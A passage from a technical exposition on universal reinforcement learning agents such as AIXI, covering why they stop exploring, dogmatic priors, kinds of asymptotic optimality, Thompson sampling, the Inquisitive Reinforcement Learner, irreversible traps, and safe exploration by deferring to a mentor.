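If the right dispenser is the generous one, the robot still gives up on it with probability 1/64. It then expects to earn 0.5 per round, and on average it does. This is 0.3 per round less than it could earn, and the loss continues forever because the robot gets no more evidence about the right dispenser. With γ = 0.999, the robot waits for a deficit of five before giving up, and the probability falls to 1/1,024, but no discount factor below 1 brings it to zero. The robot's calculations are correct, and no other policy has a higher expected value given its initial beliefs.

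### How AIXI chooses actions

AIXI makes the same calculation with every computable environment in its class. It uses a Bayesian mixture ξ, as the universal predictor does, but each environment's probabilities now depend on the agent's actions. Write w(ν|h) for the posterior weight of environment ν after a history h, and V(π, ν) for the value of policy π in ν from that history. The value of π in the mixture is then the average

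V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν|h) V(π, ν),

and AIXI follows a policy that makes this as large as possible. The maximum already includes the benefit of exploring, since a policy that gathers information early can earn more later.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior, though other agents may get more reward in particular environments. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned this into a measure of intelligence, the sum of a policy's starting values in all environments, weighted by each environment's prior weight. AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's prior. No machine can run AIXI, however. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that a machine cannot even approximate AIXI's choices in the limit, though it can do so for a version whose value is within any chosen ε of the best.

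### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI's value would approach the optimal value in every computable environment, at least on average over time. Orseau proved that it sometimes does not in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, and extended the result to agents with any fixed prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key step was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

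The idea is similar to the robot giving up. Each failed experiment lowers the weight of the environments that would have rewarded it. Eventually AIXI expects to gain less from another experiment than the reward it would give up to make it, so it keeps to what it knows. A second environment can be identical along the path AIXI follows but give more reward for an action that AIXI has stopped trying. This environment is also computable, so it is in the class. Because it produces the same history, AIXI acts the same way there and always falls short of optimal performance.

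A predictor is guaranteed to converge if its prior gives the true environment positive weight. AIXI's prior also does this, and AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value. However, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that its estimates for actions it never takes generally do not converge to their true values.

AIXI's decision to stop exploring is defensible. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes it as a judgement that further exploration is not worth the risk, and exploring too much also loses reward. But the defence depends on the prior, because the same reasoning leads to poor decisions if the prior is poor.

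### A prior that enforces any policy

Leike and Hutter showed how poor they can be. They take any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any small number ε, and construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν pays 0 forever. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

The new mixture still gives positive weight to every computable environment. While the agent follows π, the two components make identical predictions, so ν keeps 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight whatever the agent observes. Deviating is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. As long as π has an expected value above ε under the original mixture, the only optimal action is to follow π.

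For example, let π be "always open the left door" and let ε be 0.1. The agent assigns 91% probability to the environment that punishes any deviation. The right door then appears to be worth at most 0.09, compared with 0.5 for the left, so the agent never opens it. Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic prior". In one of their examples, AIXI follows a policy that predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem because, in their words, "no threat of hell can deter it".

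A small change to the prior is enough. With ε = 0.001, programs for the original reference machine need only about ten more bits on the biased one. A predictor would recover from this change, since ten bits would add only about 7 to the bound on its total squared error, but there is no limit on the total loss of an agent that never deviates from the dogma.

These results also undermine two other defences of AIXI. AIXI with one prior can have a Legg–Hutter score arbitrarily close to the minimum under another prior, and a policy that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under a suitable prior. Every policy, including AIXI, is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This is because, if a rival first departs from a policy π after some history, there is a computable environment that reproduces that history and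 then gives reward 1 forever for π's action and 0 forever for any other.

Leike and Hutter concede that the priors in these examples come from unnatural reference machines, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. If we require the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine, we still have to choose the standard machine. They also list ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always get back to any state, as an exception. In these, a Bayes-optimal agent converges to optimal behaviour if its horizon grows without limit.

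An agent with a dogmatic prior would not benefit from being able to rewrite itself, because it would judge any proposed change by the same prior and expect disaster from any program that deviates. Requiring proofs does not solve the problem either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) examines AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that runs only programs with a proof that they never overstate their own value. For a suitably chosen reference machine, no program has such a proof in standard arithmetic, assuming that arithmetic is consistent, so AIXItl has no program to run.

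### Three kinds of asymptotic optimality

A guarantee that doesn't depend on the prior has to compare the agent with the best policy for the true environment μ. Write Δₜ for the gap V* − V(π, μ) at step t, measured from the history that π itself has produced. A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class if the gap vanishes in every environment of that class, in one of three senses:

- Strong: Δₜ → 0 with probability 1.
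- Weak: (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ)/n → 0 with probability 1.
- In mean: E[Δₜ] → 0.

The gap lies between 0 and 1, so an agent is optimal in mean exactly when, for any fixed positive size, the probability of a larger gap tends to zero. Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean, but neither of those implies the other. The robot that tested the worse door in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on was weakly optimal but not optimal in mean, because its gap was certain to return at every test.

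For the reverse case, divide time into stretches, where stretch k runs from round 2ᵏ to round 2ᵏ⁺¹. Suppose an agent performs badly throughout stretch k with probability 1/k, independently of the other stretches, and otherwise performs perfectly. Its expected gap tends to zero. But the sum of 1/k is infinite, so with probability 1 there are infinitely many bad stretches. At the end of each bad stretch, about half or more of the rounds so far have been bad, so the average gap does not tend to zero.

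### The twin that pays for persistence

In 2011 Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, for any computable discount function. Their proof uses two actions, "up" and "down", and no observations apart from the reward.

In the first environment, up gives reward ½ and down gives 0, so the optimal policy always plays up and has value ½. With γ = 0.99, the next 29 rounds carry just over a quarter of the remaining weight. A policy that is about to play down 29 times in a row therefore has a value of at most ¾ × ½ = 3/8, which is at least 1/8 too low. A strongly optimal policy can be in this position only finitely often, so there is a round T after which it never starts such a run again.

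The second environment is identical to the first until round T. After that, it still gives a reward of ½ for up and 0 for down until the agent has played down 28 times in a row. The 29th consecutive down gives a reward of 1, as does every later down. The policy never plays down 28 times in a row after round T, so it receives the same rewards in both environments, and its value in the second is at most ½. A policy that switched permanently to down would receive 0 for 28 rounds and then 1 in every round, for a value of about 0.755. The gap between the two values is therefore at least ¼ at every step after T.

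The twin is computable even if the policy isn't, because the twin's program only has to contain the number T. Neither environment has any noise, so the irreducible error is zero. The policy fails because strong optimality requires it to stop running long experiments, and it then can't find a reward that only a long experiment would reveal.

Weak optimality permits long experiments if they become rare enough, but two further results limit it. First, no computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal, because an environment can reward only the opposite of what the policy does, as described earlier. Lattimore and Hutter don't consider this fatal in practice, because such an environment is about as complex as the policy that fails in it, and most of the world is not adversarial. They do see a danger when the environment contains another learning agent, since the two could become ever more complex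 in an arms race.

The second limit depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With the discount γₖ = 1/[k(k + 1)], the remaining weight at step t is 1/t, and half of it lies between steps t and 2t. The agent's horizon therefore grows in proportion to its age. After a million rounds, testing a long-term possibility takes about another million.

Lattimore and Hutter again use two environments. In the first, up gives a reward of ½ and down gives ¼. If the agent plays down from step t to step 2t, its value is at least 1/16 too low for the first half of that run. That half is a quarter of the steps up to 2t, so the agent's average value falls by at least 1/64. A weakly optimal policy can therefore make such runs only finitely often. The second environment is otherwise the same, but down gives a reward of 1 after the agent completes such a run. There, the value of a policy that has stopped making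 these runs stays at least 1/8 below optimal forever. With this discount, even an uncomputable policy cannot be weakly optimal.

### Exploring in bursts

With geometric discounting, weak optimality is possible. Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step n, it also has a 1/n chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log n steps.

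The first environment on the list that fits can change only finitely often, because the agent moves down the list and never passes the true environment. Suppose the agent settles on a wrong environment that repeatedly leads it to choose bad actions. For some fixed h, taking the truly optimal actions for h + 1 steps at these moments would reveal the error. Bursts eventually last longer than that, and each burst that starts at such a moment has a fixed positive chance of choosing those actions. With probability 1, one of them succeeds and eliminates the wrong environment. The share of time spent on bursts shrinks toward zero, and they take up roughly a hundred of the first million rounds.

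The algorithm is uncomputable because no program can list exactly the computable environments. A computer with a source of random numbers could run it for smaller classes that a program can list. Stochastic environments need a different method because a single surprising percept seldom rules out an environment.

### Thompson sampling

In 1933 William Thompson proposed choosing between treatments by drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true. Leike and colleagues adapted this method to general environments with noise and hidden states. Their agent repeats two steps:

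1. Draw an environment ρ from the posterior.
2. Follow the optimal policy for ρ for one effective horizon, which is the number of steps that carry all but a small fraction εₜ of the remaining weight.

The fraction εₜ shrinks towards zero over time. With γ = 0.99 and εₜ = 0.01, the agent draws a new environment about every 460 rounds. If the robot used this method, a deficit of three payments would reduce the probability that the right dispenser is generous to 1/65. The robot would still draw that hypothesis about once every 65 horizons and return to the right door for a long test.

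Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment μ. With probability 1 the posterior weight of μ never sinks to zero, so the agent keeps having a chance to draw it. The agent's predictions about its own path also become accurate, and that path includes the optimal policy of every environment it has a lasting chance of drawing. If ρ is one of these, then ρ and μ must eventually agree closely about both of their optimal policies, π(ρ) and π(μ). This gives

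V* = V(π(μ), μ) ≈ V(π(μ), ρ) ≤ V(π(ρ), ρ) ≈ V(π(ρ), μ).

The inequality holds because π(ρ) is the best policy for ρ. The agent's policy is therefore nearly optimal in the true environment, even if the agent has never identified it.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. In Leike and colleagues' counterexample, the agent can stay at a base that gives a reward of ½ per round, or take two unrewarded steps towards a place where a better reward may have become available. For every round, the class contains an environment in which the better reward becomes available in that round. The agent can never rule out the later rounds, so it sets out infinitely often. After the first step it would do better to turn back, but it keeps following the plan for the environment it drew. At that moment it falls short of the optimal value by at least (γ − γ²)/2, or about 0.005 for γ = 0.99. Leike and colleagues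 expect that drawing a new environment every round could solve this under strong assumptions about the discount.

Thompson sampling can also explore far more than a Bayes-optimal agent would. Suppose one door always gives a reward of 0.995. Of 1,000 other doors, one always gives 1 and the rest give nothing, but the agent doesn't know which one gives 1. A Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.99 keeps choosing the 0.995 door and loses 5 units of reward over 1,000 rounds. Thompson sampling tries about half of the 1,000 doors on average before it finds the best one. Its gap from optimal performance still goes to zero, but the agent needs a very long life to make up the reward it lost while exploring.

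### The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) settled the open question of whether a randomised policy could be strongly optimal when they presented the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq) in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Inq usually takes the Bayes-optimal action, like AIXI, but explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn.

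The measure of learning is information gain, the relative entropy from the agent's old beliefs to its new ones:

IG = Σ w(ν|new history) ln [w(ν|new history)/w(ν|old history)]

An expedition of length m is a plan for the next m steps that specifies an action for every percept the agent might receive. For each m, Inq finds the expedition with the highest expected information gain, G. It also keeps track of expeditions that it could have begun up to m − 1 steps ago. At every step it takes the action prescribed by each of these with probability

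min{1/[m²(m + 1)], ηG},

where η is a constant that sets how readily it explores. There are at most m starting points for each length, and the sum of 1/[m(m + 1)] over all m is 1, so the probabilities never add up to more than 1. With the remaining probability Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action.

Cohen and colleagues' proof starts from a prior with finite entropy, so the agent can expect to gain only a finite amount of information in its whole life. If Inq kept starting expeditions with substantial probability, it would sometimes complete them and gain more than this. The expected gain of even the best expedition of each length must therefore tend to zero, and so must the total probability of exploring. When even the most informative plan of a given length would yield almost no information, the mixture correctly predicts the consequences of all actions, including those that Inq rarely takes.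 The Bayes-optimal action is then nearly optimal in the true environment.

This argument works for any fixed number of steps ahead, so Cohen and colleagues assume a bounded horizon. This means that for every ε, there is a fixed number of steps that, at any time, covers all but a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight. Geometric discounting satisfies this assumption. They suspect that strong optimality is impossible for an agent whose horizon grows without limit.

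### Why Inq escapes the 2011 theorem

Lattimore and Hutter's proof depends on there being a round T after which the policy makes no more long runs of down. A deterministic policy in a deterministic environment produces a single history, which contains a last long run, but a random policy may never reach a last one. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores infinitely often with probability 1, because the sum of 1/t is infinite. Its value at each step is an average over its own future random choices, so the value lost by exploring at that step shrinks along with 1/t.

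Inq explores in a more directed way. Until it completes the run of 29 downs, it sees no evidence against the twin, so the twin keeps its posterior weight. The expected information gain from the run therefore stays positive, and so does the chance that Inq tries it. Other twins unlock their rewards only after later dates, but their total prior weight is finite, so the expected information gain from testing the remaining ones tends to zero.

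Inq also decides again at every step whether to continue an expedition. An agent that committed to long expeditions would have a low value each time it began one, as Thompson sampling does in the counterexample. Because Inq can stop at any step, it seldom finishes an expedition. The chance that it completes one particular 29-step expedition by this mechanism is at most (1/25,230)²⁹, or less than one in 10¹²⁷, although other expeditions may include the same actions. The theorem gives no useful limit on how long convergence takes.

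Inq is also uncomputable when its class contains all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues note that a simple change to the hostile-environment argument shows that no computable policy, even a randomised one, can be strongly optimal for that class. A machine can run Inq if the class is finite and its environments are computable.

### Information gain ignores pure noise

Some exploring agents receive a bonus for unfamiliar or unpredictable observations. This bonus can mislead them in a noisy environment, because noise never becomes predictable. Suppose a robot is in a room with a screen that shows 20 random black or white squares in every round. Each observation of the screen has an entropy of 20 ln 2, or about 13.9 nats, so a robot that seeks entropy will keep watching the screen indefinitely.

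The expected information gain of an expedition has a different form. Cohen and colleagues, following earlier work by Orseau, write it as

G = Σ w(ν|h) D(ν‖ξ),

where D(ν‖ξ) is the relative entropy between the percepts that ν predicts along the expedition and those that the mixture predicts. If every environment in the class gives the squares the same probabilities, so does the mixture, and D is zero. The screen's entropy does not appear in the formula at all.

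The robot that did not know whether an installer had swapped its sensor's wires would prefer either of two other actions to the screen. It could take one reading of a parcel in a known place. That reading is right 80% of the time under one wiring and 20% under the other, so its expected information gain is ln 2 − 0.500, or about 0.193 nats. It could also look at the wires, which gives the full ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the first time and nothing after that.

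Information gain can still lead an agent to study noise for a while. Inq's class of all computable environments includes many in which the apparent noise follows a hidden rule, and the agent can learn by testing these possibilities. The total expected gain from these tests cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, so the incentive to study the noise eventually fades. But information gain does not depend on reward, so an inquisitive agent may investigate facts that never affect its choices. Thompson sampling, by contrast, explores only by following policies that would be optimal in some plausible environment.

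### Tests in grid worlds

Cohen and colleagues compared Inq with Thompson sampling and BayesExp, an agent Lattimore had designed. BayesExp explores in committed phases and is weakly optimal in stochastic environments if its horizon grows more slowly than its age. The comparison used grids of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 tiles, each with a single dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 per visit. The results were averaged over 50 simulations, with γ = 0.99 and η = 1.

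On the smaller grid, the three agents performed about equally well. On the larger one, Inq matched BayesExp, and both outperformed Thompson sampling. The agents planned only six steps ahead, using 600 simulated futures for each decision. When Thompson sampling drew an environment whose dispenser was beyond that range, it had no basis for choosing a direction and moved at random. Inq and BayesExp always had a reason to visit unexplored tiles.

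The difference may come mostly from this short planning range. In open space, an agent can reach at most 85 tiles in six moves, about a fifth of the larger grid, and with γ = 0.99 the first six steps account for only 6% of the total discount weight. Finding a dispenser on a grid also requires little more than visiting new tiles. These tests therefore show that the idea works on small problems, but they do not cover the harder environments that motivated it.

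### Agents that predict their own returns

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still lists Thompson sampling as a remedy for AIXI's lack of exploration. All the agents described so far in this section maintain models of their environment. AIQI, the agent Kim and Lee (2026) present in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, instead forecasts the discounted reward it will collect after each available action. It usually takes the action with the highest forecast, but with a small fixed probability τ it acts at random.

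The true return is known only after many more rewards have arrived, so AIQI rotates among separate predictors. Each one forecasts only every N-th return, which leaves enough time for that return to be known before the predictor is used again. Kim and Lee prove that, with probability 1, the gap from optimal performance eventually stays at or below any chosen ε. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, their conditions allow a random action at most once in 10,000 rounds and require about 1,300 predictors. The gap need not reach zero, because AIQI never stops taking occasional random actions.

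An agent that acts at random is also slow to discover anything that takes persistence. With two actions and τ = 0.0001, it would need more than 10¹²⁴ rounds on average to complete the twin's 29 downs by chance.

AIQI also faces a grain-of-truth problem. Its predictors must include the true distribution of its own returns, but that distribution depends on its future actions, which depend on the predictors. A reflective oracle resolves this in theory. Kim and Lee use the same proof technique to repair an earlier result about Self-AIXI, an agent that learns models of its own behaviour and its environment. The earlier proof relied on assumptions they consider unjustified, which they replace with a small fixed rate of random exploration. AIQI lacks one advantage of AIXI, which can learn to act optimally from another policy's history whenever any agent can.

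The table compares the agents. All the guarantees assume that the true environment is in the class, and none rules out an agent entering a trap while it explores.

| Agent | Environment class | Further assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | All computable | A fixed prior | Best expected reward under its own prior, but not even weak optimality |
| First fitting model with random bursts | Deterministic computable | Geometric discounting | Weak optimality |
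| Thompson sampling | Any countable class | A new draw once per effective horizon | Optimality in mean |
| Inq | Any countable class | Bounded horizon, prior with finite entropy | Strong optimality |
| AIQI | Any class for which its predictors have a grain of truth | Geometric or faster discounting, fixed rate of random actions | Gap eventually at most ε, with probability 1 |

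## Irreversible mistakes

An agent in a trap counts as asymptotically optimal, as the robot did after falling down the stairwell, because the criterion measures the agent only against what it can still achieve. Leike and colleagues concede that the criterion therefore gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps. Regret measured from the start includes the reward lost because of the fall, but in some worlds no agent can keep that regret low.

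### Two doors and no clue

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with two doors. One leads to a room where it receives a reward of 1 in every round, and the other leads to a stairwell where it receives 0 forever. Nothing in the corridor shows which door is which. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a similar pair of environments that differ only in which of two actions is fatal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

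Let p be the probability that the robot opens the left door. If the left door is the good one, the robot loses an expected share 1 − p of its lifetime reward, and if the right door is good, it loses p. The two shares add up to 1, so in at least one of the two worlds the expected loss is half or more. Choosing by coin toss makes it exactly half in both. Over a million rounds, that is an expected regret of 500,000, even though the world has no noise. A program that rewrites itself does no better, because it has no evidence about the doors before it chooses. From the second round on, however, every such robot is optimal given the door it has already opened.

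Now suppose the robot receives a reward of 0.9 for each round it stays in the corridor. If it stays forever, it gets 10% less than the optimal policy in both worlds, and no policy has a better worst case. The two worlds look the same until a door opens, so whenever the robot leaves, its reward per round, averaged over the two worlds, drops from 0.9 to 0.5.

A robot that is asymptotically optimal in both worlds must leave the corridor with probability 1, because the optimal value there is 1 in either world and a robot that stays keeps a gap of 0.1 forever. In one of the worlds, it then falls with probability at least one half. The criterion therefore makes the robot accept a large risk of losing everything to avoid a certain loss of 10%.

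### Environments that forgive

Regret can grow more slowly than time if the environment forgives mistakes. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if, as t grows,

sup | E*[V*(hₜ)] − E^π[V*(hₜ)] | → 0,

where hₜ is the history before step t. The first expectation assumes optimal play up to that point, the second assumes some policy π, and the supremum runs over all policies. Even after the worst possible past, an agent that switched to the optimal policy would have almost as much to gain as one that had followed it all along.

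Suppose the agent is also asymptotically optimal in mean. Its past mistakes have then cost it almost none of the value still available, and it obtains almost all of that value. Late in its life, its expected value is therefore at most a small ε below that of any rival, including one that knew the environment from the start. These are discounted values, whereas regret is a plain sum of rewards. Leike and colleagues connect them with a lemma. If the discounted shortfall stays below ε from step t₀ on, the total shortfall over m steps is at most

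t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H(1 + ε)/(1 − ε),

where H is the number of steps that carry all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight at time m. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and t₀ = 10,000, H is 459, and the regret over a million rounds is at most about 20,400, or 2% of the largest possible reward. The share tends to zero because ε can be as small as we like, provided that H grows more slowly than m. The discount weights must also be positive and decreasing, or the agent may neglect rounds that carry little weight but count fully towards regret. The theorem gives no way to calculate t₀.

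Recoverability is stricter than it looks when discounting is geometric. If a robot needs ten rounds to walk back from a wrong turn, then with γ = 0.99 it loses 9.6% of its remaining value. This percentage is the same however late the mistake occurs, so the environment is not recoverable. With the discount γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon lengthens over time, and after a million rounds the robot loses only about 0.5% of its remaining value from the same detour.

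Without recoverability, even the policy that maximises discounted reward can have regret proportional to time. Suppose the robot can receive a reward of 0.005 per round forever, or 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.99, the immediate reward is worth as much as 0.01 per round forever, so the robot takes it, and its regret then grows by 0.005 every round.

Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, gave an earlier condition that uses long-run average reward instead of discounting. They compare an agent that acts optimally from the start with one that acts arbitrarily for k steps and then learns which environment it is in. An environment is "value-stable" if the second agent can keep up with the first from then on, apart from a loss that grows more slowly than k and an arbitrarily small loss per step. The probability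 of doing worse must also shrink fast enough, at a rate that doesn't depend on the history. For any countable class of value-stable environments, Ryabko and Hutter construct a single policy that reaches the best possible average reward in each of them.

Value-stability must hold for every environment in the class, while Leike and colleagues' regret theorem requires only the true environment to be recoverable. However, value-stability allows the loss during recovery to grow with the length of the mistake. In one example, an agent moving along an endless row of slot machines needs about √k steps to catch up after a mistake lasting k steps.

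Ryabko and Hutter also show that a loss proportional to *k* would be too much. In a rescaled version of their example, action *a* pays ½ and action *b* pays nothing in the basic world. In each of the other worlds, *b* pays 1 once the agent has taken *a* at least a certain number of times and has taken *b* more times in a row than it has taken *a* in total. The agent can always unlock the higher reward, but the required run grows with its age. To be sure of finding the reward, the agent must make such runs repeatedly. In the basic world, more than half of all rounds so far have paid nothing by the end of each run, so the average reward repeatedly falls below ¼, although the agent could have earned ½ in every round.

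### Why an agent that must become optimal everywhere tries everything

Many dangers recur, so an agent that avoids one today can still try it tomorrow. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves that, with probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually either causes any given event or loses access to it. The agent has access to an event if a situation that a program can recognise keeps recurring, and a fixed, computable plan followed from that situation would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. A similar theorem covers weakly optimal agents when the situation recurs in a positive share of all rounds.

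Suppose a robot passes a stairwell every day and could climb along the outside of the railing, but does so only three times and never again. The proof considers a twin environment that matches the real one until the fourth climb and gives a reward of 1 in every round after that. The robot never sees evidence against the twin, and in the twin its value would stay below the 1 that a fourth climb would bring. The twin is computable, so a robot with a guarantee for all computable environments must climb a fourth time. The same argument applies to every later climb. If each climb has a 1% chance of ending in a fatal fall, the robot has less than a 1% chance of surviving 459 climbs, and no chance of surviving forever.

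As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

The theorem assumes that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1, since an agent with the maximum possible reward would have no reason to try anything else. This "No Heaven" assumption is mild in a noisy world. The robot with the 80% sensor, for example, can never have a value above 0.8. The paper adds that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even if heaven is accessible. (It lists Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, which Leike and colleagues had left as an open question.)

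The requirement that the agent be optimal in every computable environment is more questionable. The proof fails if the class of environments excludes the twins in which climbing is rewarded. But to exclude them, a designer must already know that climbing is not worth trying, which is the kind of thing the agent was supposed to learn.

Losing access to an event can also be harmless. For example, a robot that fills a stairwell with concrete can no longer fall down it. The *Curiosity* paper describes an agent that can no longer reach destruction as "incapacitated", on the grounds that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it became unable to destroy itself. This reasoning is convincing for destruction by any means, but not for a single hazard such as the stairwell. The theorem also sets no time limit, and Inq completes long expeditions so rarely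 that a real machine might wear out long before its exploration destroyed it.

### Letting a mentor explore

An agent does not have to try every danger to learn about it. The *Curiosity* paper proposes Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. Mentee usually takes the action that is best under its current beliefs, but sometimes lets the mentor choose instead, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. This probability tends to zero, as Inq's probability of exploring does. Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, assuming that the environments and mentor policies it considers include the true ones, that its prior has finite entropy and that its horizon is bounded.

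Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with reward dispensers and with traps that gave −30 in every round forever. The mentor knew where the traps were, which was the most important thing to know, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee outperformed Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and it deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps.

Mentee gives up the guarantee of optimal performance in exchange for safe exploration. It can still enter a trap while following a plan it wrongly believes is best. The guarantee it does have also compares its performance with what the mentor would achieve starting from the same history. If Mentee is lying at the bottom of the stairwell, the mentor would earn no reward from there either, so the guarantee still holds.

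### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses the danger that remains when the agent acts on its own. Its agent keeps the environments with the highest posterior weight, adding them in order until they hold more than a share β of the total. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across these environments. It asks a mentor if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, and may also ask when the mentor would do better according to a randomly drawn environment and model of the mentor.

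Take any event E that has not yet happened and that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory. Let w be the prior weight of a twin that matches the true environment until E happens and pays nothing afterwards. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause E, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β)/w.

Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish this twin from the true environment. If β is close enough to 1, the twin stays among the environments the agent considers, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The designers never have to describe E. However, β may have to be extremely close to 1. If w is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, keeping the probability below 1% requires 1 − β to be no more than about 10⁻⁸.

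Leike and Hutter used the same threat of hell in their dogmatic prior to hold AIXI to a bad policy. Here the threat is deliberate, and a mentor supplies the experiments that the agent avoids because of it. As with Mentee, the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's from the same history, and the agent rarely needs to ask the mentor. The agent can also improve on the mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives ½, the agent eventually chooses the first more than half the time.

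But the safety theorem applies to any unprecedented event, good or bad, so a very pessimistic agent is also unlikely to cause a beneficial event that has never happened before. The proofs assume that the true reward never falls below some positive minimum. Cohen and Hutter offer no tractable algorithm for rich classes of environments.

### Delegating only the risky actions

Kosoy's agent aims for optimal performance measured from the start, which requires a better adviser. The adviser must never take an action that reduces the best value achievable in the long run, and in every state it must have at least some fixed probability of taking an optimal action. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each pairing a possible environment with a possible adviser, and it chooses its policies by a form of Thompson sampling. It takes an action itself only if the adviser might take that action under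 every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it delegates the choice to the adviser.

In the world with two doors, the robot has one hypothesis for each position of the stairwell. Under each hypothesis, the adviser would never open one of the doors, so the robot delegates the choice to the adviser. The adviser opens the good door, and the robot loses nothing.

Kosoy proves that the share of value lost is at most of order (1 − γ)^¼ and that the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−¼). If γ rises from 1 − 10⁻⁴ to 1 − 10⁻⁸, the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the lost share falls tenfold, and the number of delegations rises only about tenfold.

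The agent must observe the state fully, and the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses must be finite. Its designer also has to set its parameters for a particular discount factor. Making the list of hypotheses 100 times longer raises the bound on the loss more than a thousandfold.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A robot in a large world may never meet exactly the same state twice, so it has to judge when a mentor's past answer applies to a new situation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the added risk of catastrophe is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. They prove that, under this assumption alone, there are worlds where an agent that asks for help in only a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to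 cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

Suppose the situations are points on a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and each section has its own safe action. The wrong action adds no risk of catastrophe at the edges of a section and at most one in 20,000 at its centre, which is consistent with L = 1. Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action for at most 1,000 sections and must guess in the rest. It makes about 450,000 errors, each with an average risk of one in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about one in 77,000.

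The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class of limited capacity. The class must either have finite VC dimension, with situations that are not too concentrated, or meet the stricter condition of finite Littlestone dimension. Then, as the agent's planned lifetime grows, its total added risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor both tend to zero.

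In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. Their agent learns to predict the mentor's action. It follows a prediction only if the mentor has taken the same action in a sufficiently similar state before, and otherwise it asks the mentor. As a result, errors are rare and each one loses little reward. Regret is measured against the rewards the mentor would have earned on its own path from the same start, so it is large if the agent falls while the mentor reaches the good room.

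When n numbers describe a state, both the regret and the number of questions over T rounds grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For n = 1 and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 32 errors, each adding at most 0.001 to the risk. It also loses about 3% of the reward. For n = 10 the loss rises to 53%, and reducing it to 1% would take 10⁴⁴ rounds.

The agent never uses its rewards, so it cannot deliberately improve on the mentor. It must also observe the full state and measure perfectly how unfamiliar a state is. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

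### Deleting the ability to learn

A self-modification can also be a trap. Suppose the robot that doesn't know whether its wires are swapped collects evidence for three rounds, adopts the rule that did better, and deletes its learning code to save memory. There is a 10.4% chance that it has kept the wrong rule, in which case it loses 0.6 per round forever. Kosoy defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow in proportion to time. If the state includes the robot's program, the deletion fits this definition.

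The environment still allows recovery. A robot with working learning code could earn 0.8 per round from the same history, so comparing this robot with V* still shows a gap, unlike after a fall. The gap disappears if we compare the robot only with policies that its remaining code can run. Recoverability does not protect this robot, because it describes what would happen if the agent switched to the optimal policy, and the robot can no longer switch.

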